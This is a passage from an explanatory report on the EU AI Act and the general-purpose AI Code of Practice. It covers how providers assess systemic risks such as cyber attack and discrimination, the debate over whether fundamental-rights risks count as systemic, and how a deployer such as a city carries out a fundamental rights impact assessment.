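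If the model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be 5%. A model with that rate would fail 50 independent attempts in a row about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08), and the company would need 59 failures in a row to bring that figure below 5%. This is one reason why the Code requires a safety margin. The margin must also allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after the tests and people getting round its safeguards. Repeating the same test does not reduce any of these.

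### A risk from the open search: discriminatory output

The same company might worry that its new model rates people less favourably if their names are common in an ethnic minority. A recruitment firm, a landlord and a bank could all build tools on the model, and any bias could affect the same people through all three tools.

This risk should at least make the company's initial list. Samwald and colleagues name non-discrimination among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile it. The company must then decide whether the risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain. The number of firms that use the model and the number of people their tools assess could be evidence of the third. The first is much harder to show because older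 and smaller models discriminate too, and whether any rights risk can meet this condition is disputed.

If the company decides that the risk of discrimination isn't systemic, it does not need to write a scenario for that risk, run a rigorous evaluation or decide how much discrimination is acceptable. Its Model Report must describe how it searched for risks of all five types, but the Code does not expressly require the company to list every risk it rejected and explain why. The company must keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the AI Office may have to ask to find out why the company decided the risk wasn't systemic.

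If the risk stays in the assessment, the company needs the same kinds of evidence as for the cyber attack. Its scenario might involve several recruitment tools that rank the same applicants too low, so that they get no job interviews anywhere. For background research, the company could collect statistics on discrimination in hiring and interview or consult people from vulnerable groups, but it may choose other methods.

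To evaluate the model, the company could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name and compare the ratings. It should do this in a setup that resembles a real recruitment tool, because the same model may behave differently with different instructions. The test may have to be large. If the model recommends about half of all applicants, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes roughly 39,000 unpaired CVs per group, assuming the conventional 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level. Pairing the CVs reduces the number, often by a lot. An AI company can easily generate that many CVs, but few employers see enough applicants to notice such a gap, even though it would mean 10,000 fewer recommendations per million applicants from the disadvantaged group.

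Probability and severity are harder to estimate for discrimination than for an outage. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that a probability, such as a 40% chance of rain, means little until the event is defined. They are writing about the risk classification of AI systems, but the same problem arises when assessing models. A single biased rating is almost certain to happen but may do little harm, while the exclusion of a whole group from a profession is much less likely but far worse. A company could define the event in whichever way gives the more favourable result. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking" and warn that it becomes possible when regulated companies are left to choose the method.

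The acceptance criteria can also differ. Discriminatory bias is a tendency rather than a capability, so tiers based on capability don't suit it well, and the Code lets the company use other appropriate criteria in such cases. The company might set a maximum gap in how the model treats different groups across a range of tasks, but it would have to choose the figure itself. An average gap can also hide a serious problem, since a model that treats groups equally in most tasks may still discriminate severely when it assesses tenants.

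A serious incident can lead signatories to reconsider a risk they dropped from the assessment. If their model directly or indirectly led to an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, they must report it as a serious incident, whether or not the original assessment included the risk. They must also use information about such incidents when they next identify systemic risks. However, this happens only after someone has suffered the discrimination and it has been traced to the model.

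### Deciding to proceed and reporting the result

The company may release the model only if it finds each identified risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise, before going ahead, it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting access, withholding the model or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks. The same rule applies to continued development and internal use, so a finding of unacceptable risk can in principle stop work on a model long before its planned release.

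Companies assess their own models under the Code, which includes measures to limit the conflict of interest. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the four responsibilities that each signatory must assign: overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a company has assigned these properly if, among other things, the executive who supports and monitors the assessments does not also run research or product development. This separation should make it easier for the executive to object to a release, but the executive still works for a company that wants to sell the model.

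The company sets out its case in the Model Report. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report must include:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it, and how people use it or are likely to use it
- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold
- the results of identifying, modelling and estimating the risks, with a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
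- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an explanation of the methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations, and how the company protects the model from theft
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using one
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months

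The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report. The Code does not make release depend on the AI Office's approval, so a model may have millions of users before the AI Office finishes reading the report. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

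For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also update any model's report when new facts materially undermine the case for accepting the risks, for instance after a serious incident or a change in how people use the model. If the company deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines that case, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

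Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to tell the AI Office about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for infringements of rules that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a recruitment tool.

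### Choices that weaken the result

A company can follow all these steps and still produce a weak assessment. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a model's safety profile depends on decisions about what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is a little too strong for signatories, which must justify their acceptance criteria and keep a record of key decisions. But the record goes to the AI Office only on request, and two companies can justify quite different choices. GovAI found that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make evaluations of biological risk hard to compare across providers.

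Having too few scenarios, or scenarios with too little detail, can do the most damage because later steps depend on them. The Code requires scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail but sets no minimum. If the company imagines only an amateur attacker working alone, its evaluators may need to match only what that amateur could get out of the model. Test results will then be lower, the model may stay below a tier it would otherwise have reached, and the company may never add the safeguards that tier requires. The company can also underestimate discrimination risk if its only scenario is a chatbot making offensive remarks and it doesn't consider the model's use in recruitment.

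Weak elicitation can make a capable model look safe even when the scenarios are good. Suppose a model completes a difficult attack in one attempt out of ten. A company that allows one attempt per test would report a 10% success rate, but someone who can try 20 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^20), assuming the attempts are independent. The wording of a test can matter too. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) warns that existing benchmarks often cover only a small part of real use. Its open index therefore runs benchmark items in their original form, in altered versions that keep the same intent, and in more realistic scenarios where the model acts as an agent. But the index covers only the Code's four specified risks, so it is little help in assessing discrimination.

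Outside evaluators could catch some of these problems, but they are in short supply. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that the field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. It plans to take this into account in enforcement. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office has since held on the qualifications and independence evaluators need.

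A company can also avoid part of the work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For each risk it wants to treat this way, the company must find no materially different scenario, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, or any other reasonable ground, that suggests a material increase in risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every identified risk, the company also doesn't need to update the Model Report every six months.

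This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already assessed thoroughly. But the earlier model need not have gone through the Code's process. Samwald and colleagues allow any model that was on the market before they published the chapter to serve as the reference, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore skip part of a later assessment even if it assessed the earlier model poorly or not at all.

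A company will find it hard to use the exemption for the risk of cyber attacks when its new model is much better at hacking, because benchmark scores will show the improvement. The exemption could be easier to use for the risk of discrimination. A new model may score the same as its predecessor on a bias test but be good enough at other tasks that ten times as many employers adopt it. The Code treats the number of users as a source of systemic risk in itself, but a company that compares only benchmark scores would miss the increase.

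## Deciding whether a fundamental rights risk counts as systemic

A company that suspects its new model of discriminating has to analyse that risk fully under the Code only if the risk is systemic. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines the term in one long sentence, and lawyers, legislators and the Code's drafters disagree about what it means. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the sentence, which sets the three conditions that the Code takes over as essential characteristics:

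- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It must have a significant impact on the "Union market", either through the models' reach or because it harms, or could foreseeably harm, fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it and the people who use them.

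Fundamental rights appear only in the market condition, as one of the reasons why a risk might affect the market. A risk can therefore do grave harm to rights and still fall outside the definition. But Recital 110, as reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the rules on general-purpose models, includes harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy among the systemic risks that these models could pose. A recital can help a court choose between two readings of an article, but it can't remove a condition. The definition in Article 3(65) has more than one reasonable interpretation. Christoph Winter, who edits a Cambridge commentary on the Act, said in an Institute for Law & AI announcement that the same is true of many of the Act's most consequential provisions on these models.

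### What "specific" could mean

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh set out three readings of "specific". The readings differ over what has to be special about the most advanced models: the category of risk, the level of risk, or only the capability behind the risk.

On the category reading, a type of risk is systemic only if the most advanced models pose it and other models don't. This excludes large-scale discrimination, because older and smaller models discriminate too. But older models can also give some help with cyber attacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, so the category reading would exclude most of the Code's specified risks as well. Legislators are unlikely to have intended a definition that covers so little.

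On the level reading, a risk that older models also pose can be systemic, as long as the most advanced models pose clearly more of it. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider would compare that combination across models. For example, the risk is systemic if a new model gives a would-be bioterrorist far more help than an older one does, but not if the risk is roughly the same in both, even if it is high.

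On the level reading, whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk has no fixed answer, because the evidence is mixed. According to the research that Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh review, larger models trained with human or AI feedback show less of certain explicit biases, such as openly prejudiced statements. But implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations and choices, seems to increase with size in OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cites research that found greater scale can make models more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even while the models get better at understanding the dialect. This is the kind of evidence the level reading requires, since bias and capability rose together. But it concerns an American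 dialect and models from early 2024 or before, so a provider would have to run similar tests on its own model and in European languages.

The answer also depends on how the provider measures the "level" of risk. Suppose an older model recommends minority applicants 3 percentage points less often than identical applicants from the majority, and employers use it to screen a million minority applicants a year, who lose 30,000 recommendations as a result. Its successor has a gap of only 1 point, but is so much better at the job that employers use it to screen 10 million minority applicants a year, who lose 100,000 recommendations. The bias in each decision has fallen by two-thirds, but the total harm has more than tripled. Discrimination is not systemic if the level of risk is the chance that a given applicant is wronged, but it probably is if the level is the total harm.

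Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh count the total harm. They argue that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so large-scale discrimination is specifically linked to those models. A provider could object that the definition's market condition already covers reach, so using reach to prove specificity counts it twice. The Code gives this objection some support, because it lists dependence on reach as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks, not an essential one. The provider could add that applicants would have lost 300,000 recommendations with the older model if employers had used it as widely. But employers used it less because it was less capable. At least in this example, the extra harm comes from the newer model's greater capability, so counting it seems the better view.

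Other rights risks come out differently on the level reading:

- **False statements about people.** ChatGPT once wrongly connected a Norwegian man to child murder. Such errors are becoming rarer: Chelli and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh cite, measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. A provider could still argue that a more advanced model makes its errors more convincing and so more harmful, but this is a difficult case to make.
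- **Sexual images of real people.** Image models well behind the leaders already produce these, so the most advanced models may add little to the risk.
- **Surveillance.** If a model could work out who wrote thousands of anonymous posts, and older models could not, its threat to privacy would have grown with its capabilities. This risk would fit the level reading about as well as cyber attack does.

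On the inclusive reading, a risk is systemic if it comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Writing text is such a capability, so discrimination and false statements both count. But this reading leaves the word "specific" with almost no effect. Article 51 also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which suggests that legislators had something more advanced than writing text in mind.

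| Reading of "specific" | Large-scale discrimination | Model-assisted cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Category: only the most advanced models pose this type of risk | Not systemic | Not systemic |
| Level: the most advanced models pose clearly more of the risk | Depends on the test results and on whether wider use counts | Systemic if the model helps attackers much more than older ones do |
| Inclusive: the risk comes from any capability that the most advanced models have | Systemic | Systemic |

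Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the level reading prevails. They cite Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines for model providers, which treat high-impact capabilities as unique to the most advanced models. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter hold a similar view. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they ask the Commission to announce that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their request suggests the point was still open in July 2025.

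Under the level reading, a risk could stop counting as systemic while the harm continues, because the most advanced models keep changing. Suppose a provider finds in 2026 that its model discriminates far more subtly than older ones, and treats the risk as systemic. By 2028 every leading model may do the same, and the 2026 model may no longer be among the most advanced. The risk could then fall outside the definition even though employers still use the model and it still discriminates in the same way. A provider can also influence the result by choosing which models to compare with its own. A new model may look much riskier than one from 2022 but no riskier than last year's. The Act doesn't specify which comparison is right, so the provider should at least explain its choice.

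### Impact on the market and spread at scale

The condition about the "Union market" has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, a risk counts only if it significantly affects economic or commercial interests. The argument for this reading is that the EU adopted the Act largely under its power to harmonise rules for the internal market, and that the Act grew out of product safety law.

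Large-scale discrimination in hiring can pass even the narrow test. A biased model that keeps good candidates out of suitable jobs leaves employers with worse matches, and biased credit scoring cuts some groups off from capital. These harms are plainly economic, though a provider would have to show that the effect is large.

The result is the opposite when the same kind of bias affects a decision outside the economy. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) notes that errors in AI translation have led to the rejection of refugees' asylum applications. Suppose a widely used model translates some refugees' languages much worse than others. This could seriously affect the rights to asylum and equal treatment but barely show up in any economic figure, so the risk would fail the narrow test.

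On the broad reading, the "Union market" includes the legal order that governs it, and fundamental rights are part of that order, so the asylum case meets the market requirement. This reading fits the Act's stated purpose, which includes protecting fundamental rights, and Annex III, whose uses include migration and the courts. It also fits the definition's own list, which includes harms that are not mainly commercial, such as damage to public health or to society as a whole. But the definition still seems to require an effect on the market in addition to the effect on rights, and if every serious violation of rights automatically affects the market, the word "market" adds nothing. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh prefer the broad reading but admit that the wording is inconclusive.

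The condition about spread is easier to meet, because the risk only has to be *able* to spread. It also helps separate discrimination that comes from the model from discrimination introduced downstream. If a model has learned to associate certain names with low-skilled work, every recruitment tool built on it may inherit the association. But if one recruitment firm introduces bias by adding its own past hiring decisions, the bias stays within that firm's product. The model's provider can't reasonably be expected to find that bias, so it belongs in the firm's risk management and in the deployer's FRIA where one is required.

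### How rights risks came off the Code's list

The specified risks once included discrimination. The first draft of the Code, which the AI Office published on 14 November 2024 according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, named large-scale discrimination as one of six types of risk that signatories would treat as systemic.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on its mandatory list of five systemic risks. Its examples were models that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people, and applications that inherit illegal discriminatory patterns from the underlying model. A secondary list, which signatories had to consider when looking for further systemic risks, included privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

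The drafters also said that, in choosing the five, they had considered whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that aspects of it could be assessed. They didn't say a risk had to meet all three. Still, they seem to have thought in December 2024 that it was reasonable to ask model providers to assess discrimination.

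The chairs changed their position three months later, in the third draft, published on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), highlighted the draft's more streamlined structure. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories no longer committed to treating discrimination as a systemic risk. Instead, they committed to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough for further work. An appendix listed discrimination and other rights risks for "potential consideration". According to CDT, providers were to consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, but select one only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

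CDT published its criticism of the draft on 18 March. CAIDP, a research group that had taken part in the drafting, complained that the draft made it optional to assess discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy. On 25 March eight of the Act's negotiators, including Parliament's rapporteur and the former Spanish minister who had represented the Council, wrote to the Commission's vice-president for technology. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues said they had never intended to make assessing these risks voluntary. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty.

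Benifei and colleagues make a legal argument that differs from all three readings of "specific". They say that the drafters confused the question of which models the duties cover with the question of which risks the providers of those models must then assess. In their view, capabilities matter when deciding whether a model is covered. Once it is, its provider must assess all the large-scale risks it poses, including risks to rights, and no further test of significance or severity is needed. They compare this with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess effects on rights without first proving that those effects are unique to large platforms.

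This would be a sensible way to organise the law, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh recommend that a future version of the Act separate the two questions in much the same way. It is less convincing as an account of the present Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks", and Article 3(65) defines that term using the same condition that the negotiators want to confine to coverage. The negotiators leave out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" when they quote the definition. They know what they meant to agree, but a court will give more weight to the Act's text than to a letter written nine months after its adoption.

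The negotiators also slightly overstated the change by calling the assessment "entirely voluntary", because the third draft's preamble recognised that a gap in the Code did not release providers from their duty under the Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The more serious complaint was that a provider that followed the draft would have had little reason to look for rights risks.

Why the drafters made the change is less clear. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed, at a time when the EU's technology rules were causing tension with the United States. Civil society groups feared that the chairs were under pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence behind it. The drafters also gave legal and practical reasons that deserve an answer. After meeting the AI Office's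 experts, Benifei told Fortune that there was "space for improvement".

The final text of July 2025 partly addressed the critics' objections. It made the open search for rights risks mandatory and gave examples, including privacy, freedom of expression, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But it did not return discrimination to the specified list, and a risk still had to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider can therefore still stop assessing a rights risk once it decides that older models pose it just as much. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

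### The case for the narrow approach

The best practical reason for leaving rights off the specified list is that harm to rights depends on context. The same ranking of job applicants may be lawful in one setting and discriminatory in another, depending on the job, the other evidence and what the employer does with the ranking. Deployers and system providers can see this context, but the model's developer mostly can't. The harm from a cyber attack depends less on context, because breaking into a power grid is harmful almost regardless of who does it.

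CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter by groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation, responds that the way developers train and fine-tune a model also creates these risks. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares general-purpose models to car engines, because regulators set safety standards for the engine rather than separately certifying each vehicle built with it. The comparison works for biases that persist across many sets of instructions, which usually only the model's developer can correct at their source. It works less well for biases that depend on the instructions, because an engine with a cracked block is faulty in any car, whereas a model that rates CVs fairly under one set of instructions may rate them unfairly under another.

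CDT quotes a related reason from the third draft, which is that other rules are "better" suited to these risks, including the Act's own rules for AI systems. CDT replies that many products built on these models are not high-risk, so those rules barely apply to them, and that the FRIA covers only a small set of deployers. Even Article 9 requires risk management only for risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. CDT concludes that Article 9 won't reach a risk that comes from the model. That goes too far, since the system's provider can choose a different model, filter its output or withhold names from the model. But if every suitable model has the same bias and the filters don't work well, the provider has few good options.

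Supporters of the narrow approach can also argue, with some justification, that methods for measuring harm to rights at the model level are immature. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* proposed a three-stage method for such assessments only in October 2025, after the Code was final. Measuring a difference between two groups is fairly easy, as with the paired CVs, but no test alone can establish whether the difference is unlawful or how much of it is acceptable.

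This argument would also apply to loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are on the specified list even though nobody can measure them very precisely. The Code's recitals call on signatories to take a precautionary approach, particularly to systemic risks that science can't yet assess completely. Weak methods are therefore a reason for wide safety margins and more research, but a poor reason for treating a risk as optional. In the second draft, it was also enough that methods existed or "can reasonably be developed".

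CDT and its co-signatories object to the argument that the Code should make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already use. They say almost none of those frameworks properly covers rights, so building on them would repeat the omission. They seem right on this point, since convenience can explain why the list is short but can't show that it satisfies Article 55.

Some of the critics' legal points are better than the negotiators' main one. CDT points to the duty to report serious incidents, which covers infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission can also set its own specifications if technical standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. It would be strange for the Act to require a report after a model has caused discrimination but never require an assessment of whether it might. The word "specific" still applies, but these provisions are good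 reasons to reject a reading of it that would exclude nearly every rights risk.

### What providers do

The model's provider applies the definition first, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Samuel Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act builds uncertainty about these models into the law, rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. Theodoros Karathanasis, in a paper presented in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" ambiguous and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity.

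In early 2025, CDT and its co-signatories reviewed the safety frameworks that the Code's drafters had cited as existing industry practice, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. They found that only one, which they do not name, set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. The frameworks of Google and Meta, among others, did not cover bias and discrimination at all.

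That finding comes from campaigners who were arguing for a broader Code, and it covers frameworks that companies wrote before the Code was final, mostly to deal with catastrophic risks. A company that leaves discrimination out of its framework may still test for it elsewhere. The finding is therefore evidence of where companies started, but not of how signatories such as Google, Microsoft or Anthropic have treated rights risks since they began to follow the final text.

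A reader can check a signatory's documents for three things: whether they name discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression as a systemic risk, whether the company tested for that risk, and what result it would have considered unacceptable. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, may report a good score on a bias benchmark. That score shows only that the company tested for bias, and if the company never set a limit, no score could have stopped the release.

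An omitted risk is harder to interpret because the published summary may not show how the company ruled it out. The company may have carefully compared its model with older ones and found no increase in discrimination, or it may have dismissed the risk with little analysis. Outside evaluators are unlikely to notice the difference, because the Code requires them to test only for the systemic risks that the company has identified. The AI Office can ask for the company's reasoning. The useful details are which older model the company used for comparison, what it measured, and whether it counted the people affected.

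## Carrying out the use-level assessment

A public body that uses a model for benefit decisions has to examine the effect on its own claimants, whatever the model's provider has concluded about discrimination in general. In case A, for example, a city uses an assistant built on a frontier model to rank housing benefit claims and flag the ones it rates as doubtful. A caseworker checks each flagged claim while the family waits for its money. All the figures for the city are invented.

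### The six elements of Article 27(1)

Under Article 27(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the assessment begins with a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose. "The tool supports caseworkers" would be too vague, because the harm depends on what happens after the tool flags a claim. The city should record who sees the flag, whether the caseworker reads the claim before or after seeing it, how long a check takes and whether the city pays the family during the check. It should also compare this process with the supplier's instructions. If the supplier sells the tool for ranking claims by urgency and the city uses it to look for fraud, the city is using it outside its intended purpose, which is a more serious problem than a badly written FRIA.

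Element (b) is the period and frequency of use. The city plans to run the tool every working day for three years. Each year it receives about 40,000 claims from eligible people, plus others from people who are not eligible. Volume determines how many people an error rate affects. A 1% error rate would affect 400 families a year in this city, compared with four in a village with 400 claims.

The deployer must then identify (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context. For the city, these include the claimants, their children and anyone else in the household. The city also needs to consider some claimants separately, such as those who write in a second language, rely on a helper to fill in the form, or have no fixed address. It will find a difference between groups only if it has separated them. According to its records, 8,000 of the 40,000 eligible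 claims are written in a second language.

Element (d), the core of the assessment, covers the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the information the system's provider must supply. In the city's case, the main risk is that the tool flags an eligible family's claim.

| Eligible claims | Number a year | Wrongful flag rate | Wrongful flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a second language | 8,000 | 7% | 560 |
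| All others | 32,000 | 4% | 1,280 |
| Total | 40,000 | 4.6% | 1,840 |

If the tool wrongly flagged second-language claims at the same 4% rate as the others, that group would have 320 wrongful flags a year rather than 560, so the gap accounts for 240. The other 1,600 would happen even if the tool treated both groups alike, so a city that looked only for discrimination would miss most of the harm. It would also need to compare the two groups, because the overall error rate of 4.6% doesn't reveal the discrimination.

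The city has to measure these rates itself by running the tool on past claims that it knows were eligible. Telling a 7% rate from a 4% rate takes about 900 claims in each group, under the usual statistical assumptions. The city receives that many eligible second-language claims in about six weeks. A town with 400 a year would need more than two years' worth, so small deployers will often have to pool their data or rely on someone else's test.

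The language of a form is easy to record, but testing for bias by ethnic origin or disability usually requires sensitive data that has special protection under the GDPR. The Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect bias. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers, though Article 4a(2) does not require them to run the test. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. The deployer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. No other party may have access to the data, so the city could give its supplier the result of a test but not the records behind it.

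Element (e) describes how the deployer will carry out human oversight, following the instructions for use. Many deployers will probably rely on human oversight more than on any other safeguard, but it can widen the relative disparity between groups. Suppose the city's caseworkers recognise 80% of wrongful flags on ordinary claims but only 70% on second-language claims, because some of the latter are harder to follow. They then wrongly refuse 256 of the 32,000 ordinary claims (0.8%) and 168 of the 8,000 second-language claims (2.1%). Second-language claimants were 1.75 times as likely as other claimants to be wrongly flagged by the tool, but after human review they are 2.6 times as likely to be wrongly refused the benefit.

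The FRIA should therefore set out how much time caseworkers have for each claim, what languages they read, whether they can overrule the tool without asking a manager, and what training they receive. The Digital Omnibus softened the general duty on AI literacy, so deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

The last element is (f), the measures to be taken if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The city needs to name someone who can suspend the tool, and to say how it will correct a wrong refusal and pay what it owes. It should not rely on complaints to reveal the problem, because a manager who read only the complaints log could wrongly conclude that there was no language problem. If 30% of wrongly refused claimants in the majority complain but only 10% of those who wrote in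 a second language do, the city will receive about 77 complaints from the first group and 17 from the second. Second-language claimants would make up 18% of complainants, slightly less than their 20% share of eligible claims, although they suffer 40% of the wrongful refusals.

### Reusing, updating and notifying

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, Article 27(2) of the EU AI Act lets a deployer rely on earlier FRIAs or the provider's existing impact assessments. The Act doesn't define "similar". Suppose a neighbouring city buys the same tool and has as many eligible claims, but 40% of them are in a second language. Even if each language's error rate is the same as in the first city, the gap between them would cause 480 extra wrongful flags a year instead of 240, and the second city may have fewer caseworkers who can read the claims. It could reasonably reuse the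 test results, but not the oversight measures, the complaints procedure or the description of the affected groups.

A provider's assessment is also a weaker substitute for the city's own because the provider wants to sell the product and has never seen the city's caseworkers at work. The city can use the provider's measurements, but it should check whether they come from claimants like its own.

After the first use, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. The Act sets no review date and leaves this judgment to the deployer, which would also have to do the extra work. A city that never measures its error rates may not notice that they have changed. The simplest remedy is for the city to commit in its first FRIA to a review whenever specific events occur.

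The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority by submitting the completed template. It doesn't need the authority's approval, and there is no waiting period. Article 27 doesn't expressly require a new notification after an update, but a careful deployer will send the new version anyway, because otherwise the authority could be holding a description of a process that the deployer abandoned years ago.

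Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Different rules apply to policing, migration and border control, where the entries are not public. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documentation. A recital of the Digital Omnibus clarifies that they should send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. Article 27 does not give people who are wrongly flagged a right to see the assessment.

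### What a data protection impact assessment can supply

The city will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as well, because it is using new technology to evaluate people's entitlement to a benefit. The DPIA and the fundamental rights assessment overlap, but each leaves out different things.

| | DPIA (Article 35 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and proportionality | The organisation must assess them | Not among the six elements |
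| Views of the people affected | The organisation must seek them where appropriate | Only a recital suggests involving them |
| Period and frequency of use | Not listed | Required |
| Human oversight | Not listed | Required |
| High risk that remains after safeguards | The organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts | No equivalent |
| Submission of the result | No general duty | Notification to the market surveillance authority |

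Article 27 oddly omits necessity and proportionality, the test by which EU law judges most restrictions of rights. A city could complete all six elements without asking whether it needs the tool. The DPIA fills part of this gap and also provides a stronger check. If it shows that a high risk would remain, the data protection authority has up to eight weeks to advise and can extend that period by six weeks.

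Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* explains that, under the Act's original rule, a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. This left it unclear whether the FRIA was a separate document or a supplement to the DPIA. The European Parliament and Council replaced that rule with a new Article 27(4), which allows a FRIA to reuse or cross-refer to parts of the DPIA. It allows the same for the equivalent assessment that police forces carry out under their own data protection rules.

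This saves work, but the permission covers only obligations that the DPIA already meets. The city can copy any good description of the claims process from its DPIA. But if the DPIA's only statement on discrimination is "risk of bias: low", a cross-reference to it doesn't satisfy element (d). Copying is safer than cross-referring, because the market surveillance authority receives the completed template and may not have the DPIA.

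DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the DPIA and the FRIA. It opens with a shared description of the data processing, the AI system and the organisations involved. Separate sections are for deciding whether the project needs each assessment. The DPIA part includes legal basis, children's data, the opinion of the people concerned and proportionality. This arrangement makes sense because both assessments rely on the same facts about the system and differ only in their questions about its effects. The danger is that data protection specialists will fill in the whole form and treat the other rights only briefly.

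### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire deployers will have to complete. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Once the final version is out, deployers must use it for the FRIA and for the notification. An online tool on the Commission's AI Act platform will help them fill it in. The accompanying explanatory notice covers when to carry out the assessment and how the deployer's duty relates to the duties of the system's provider.

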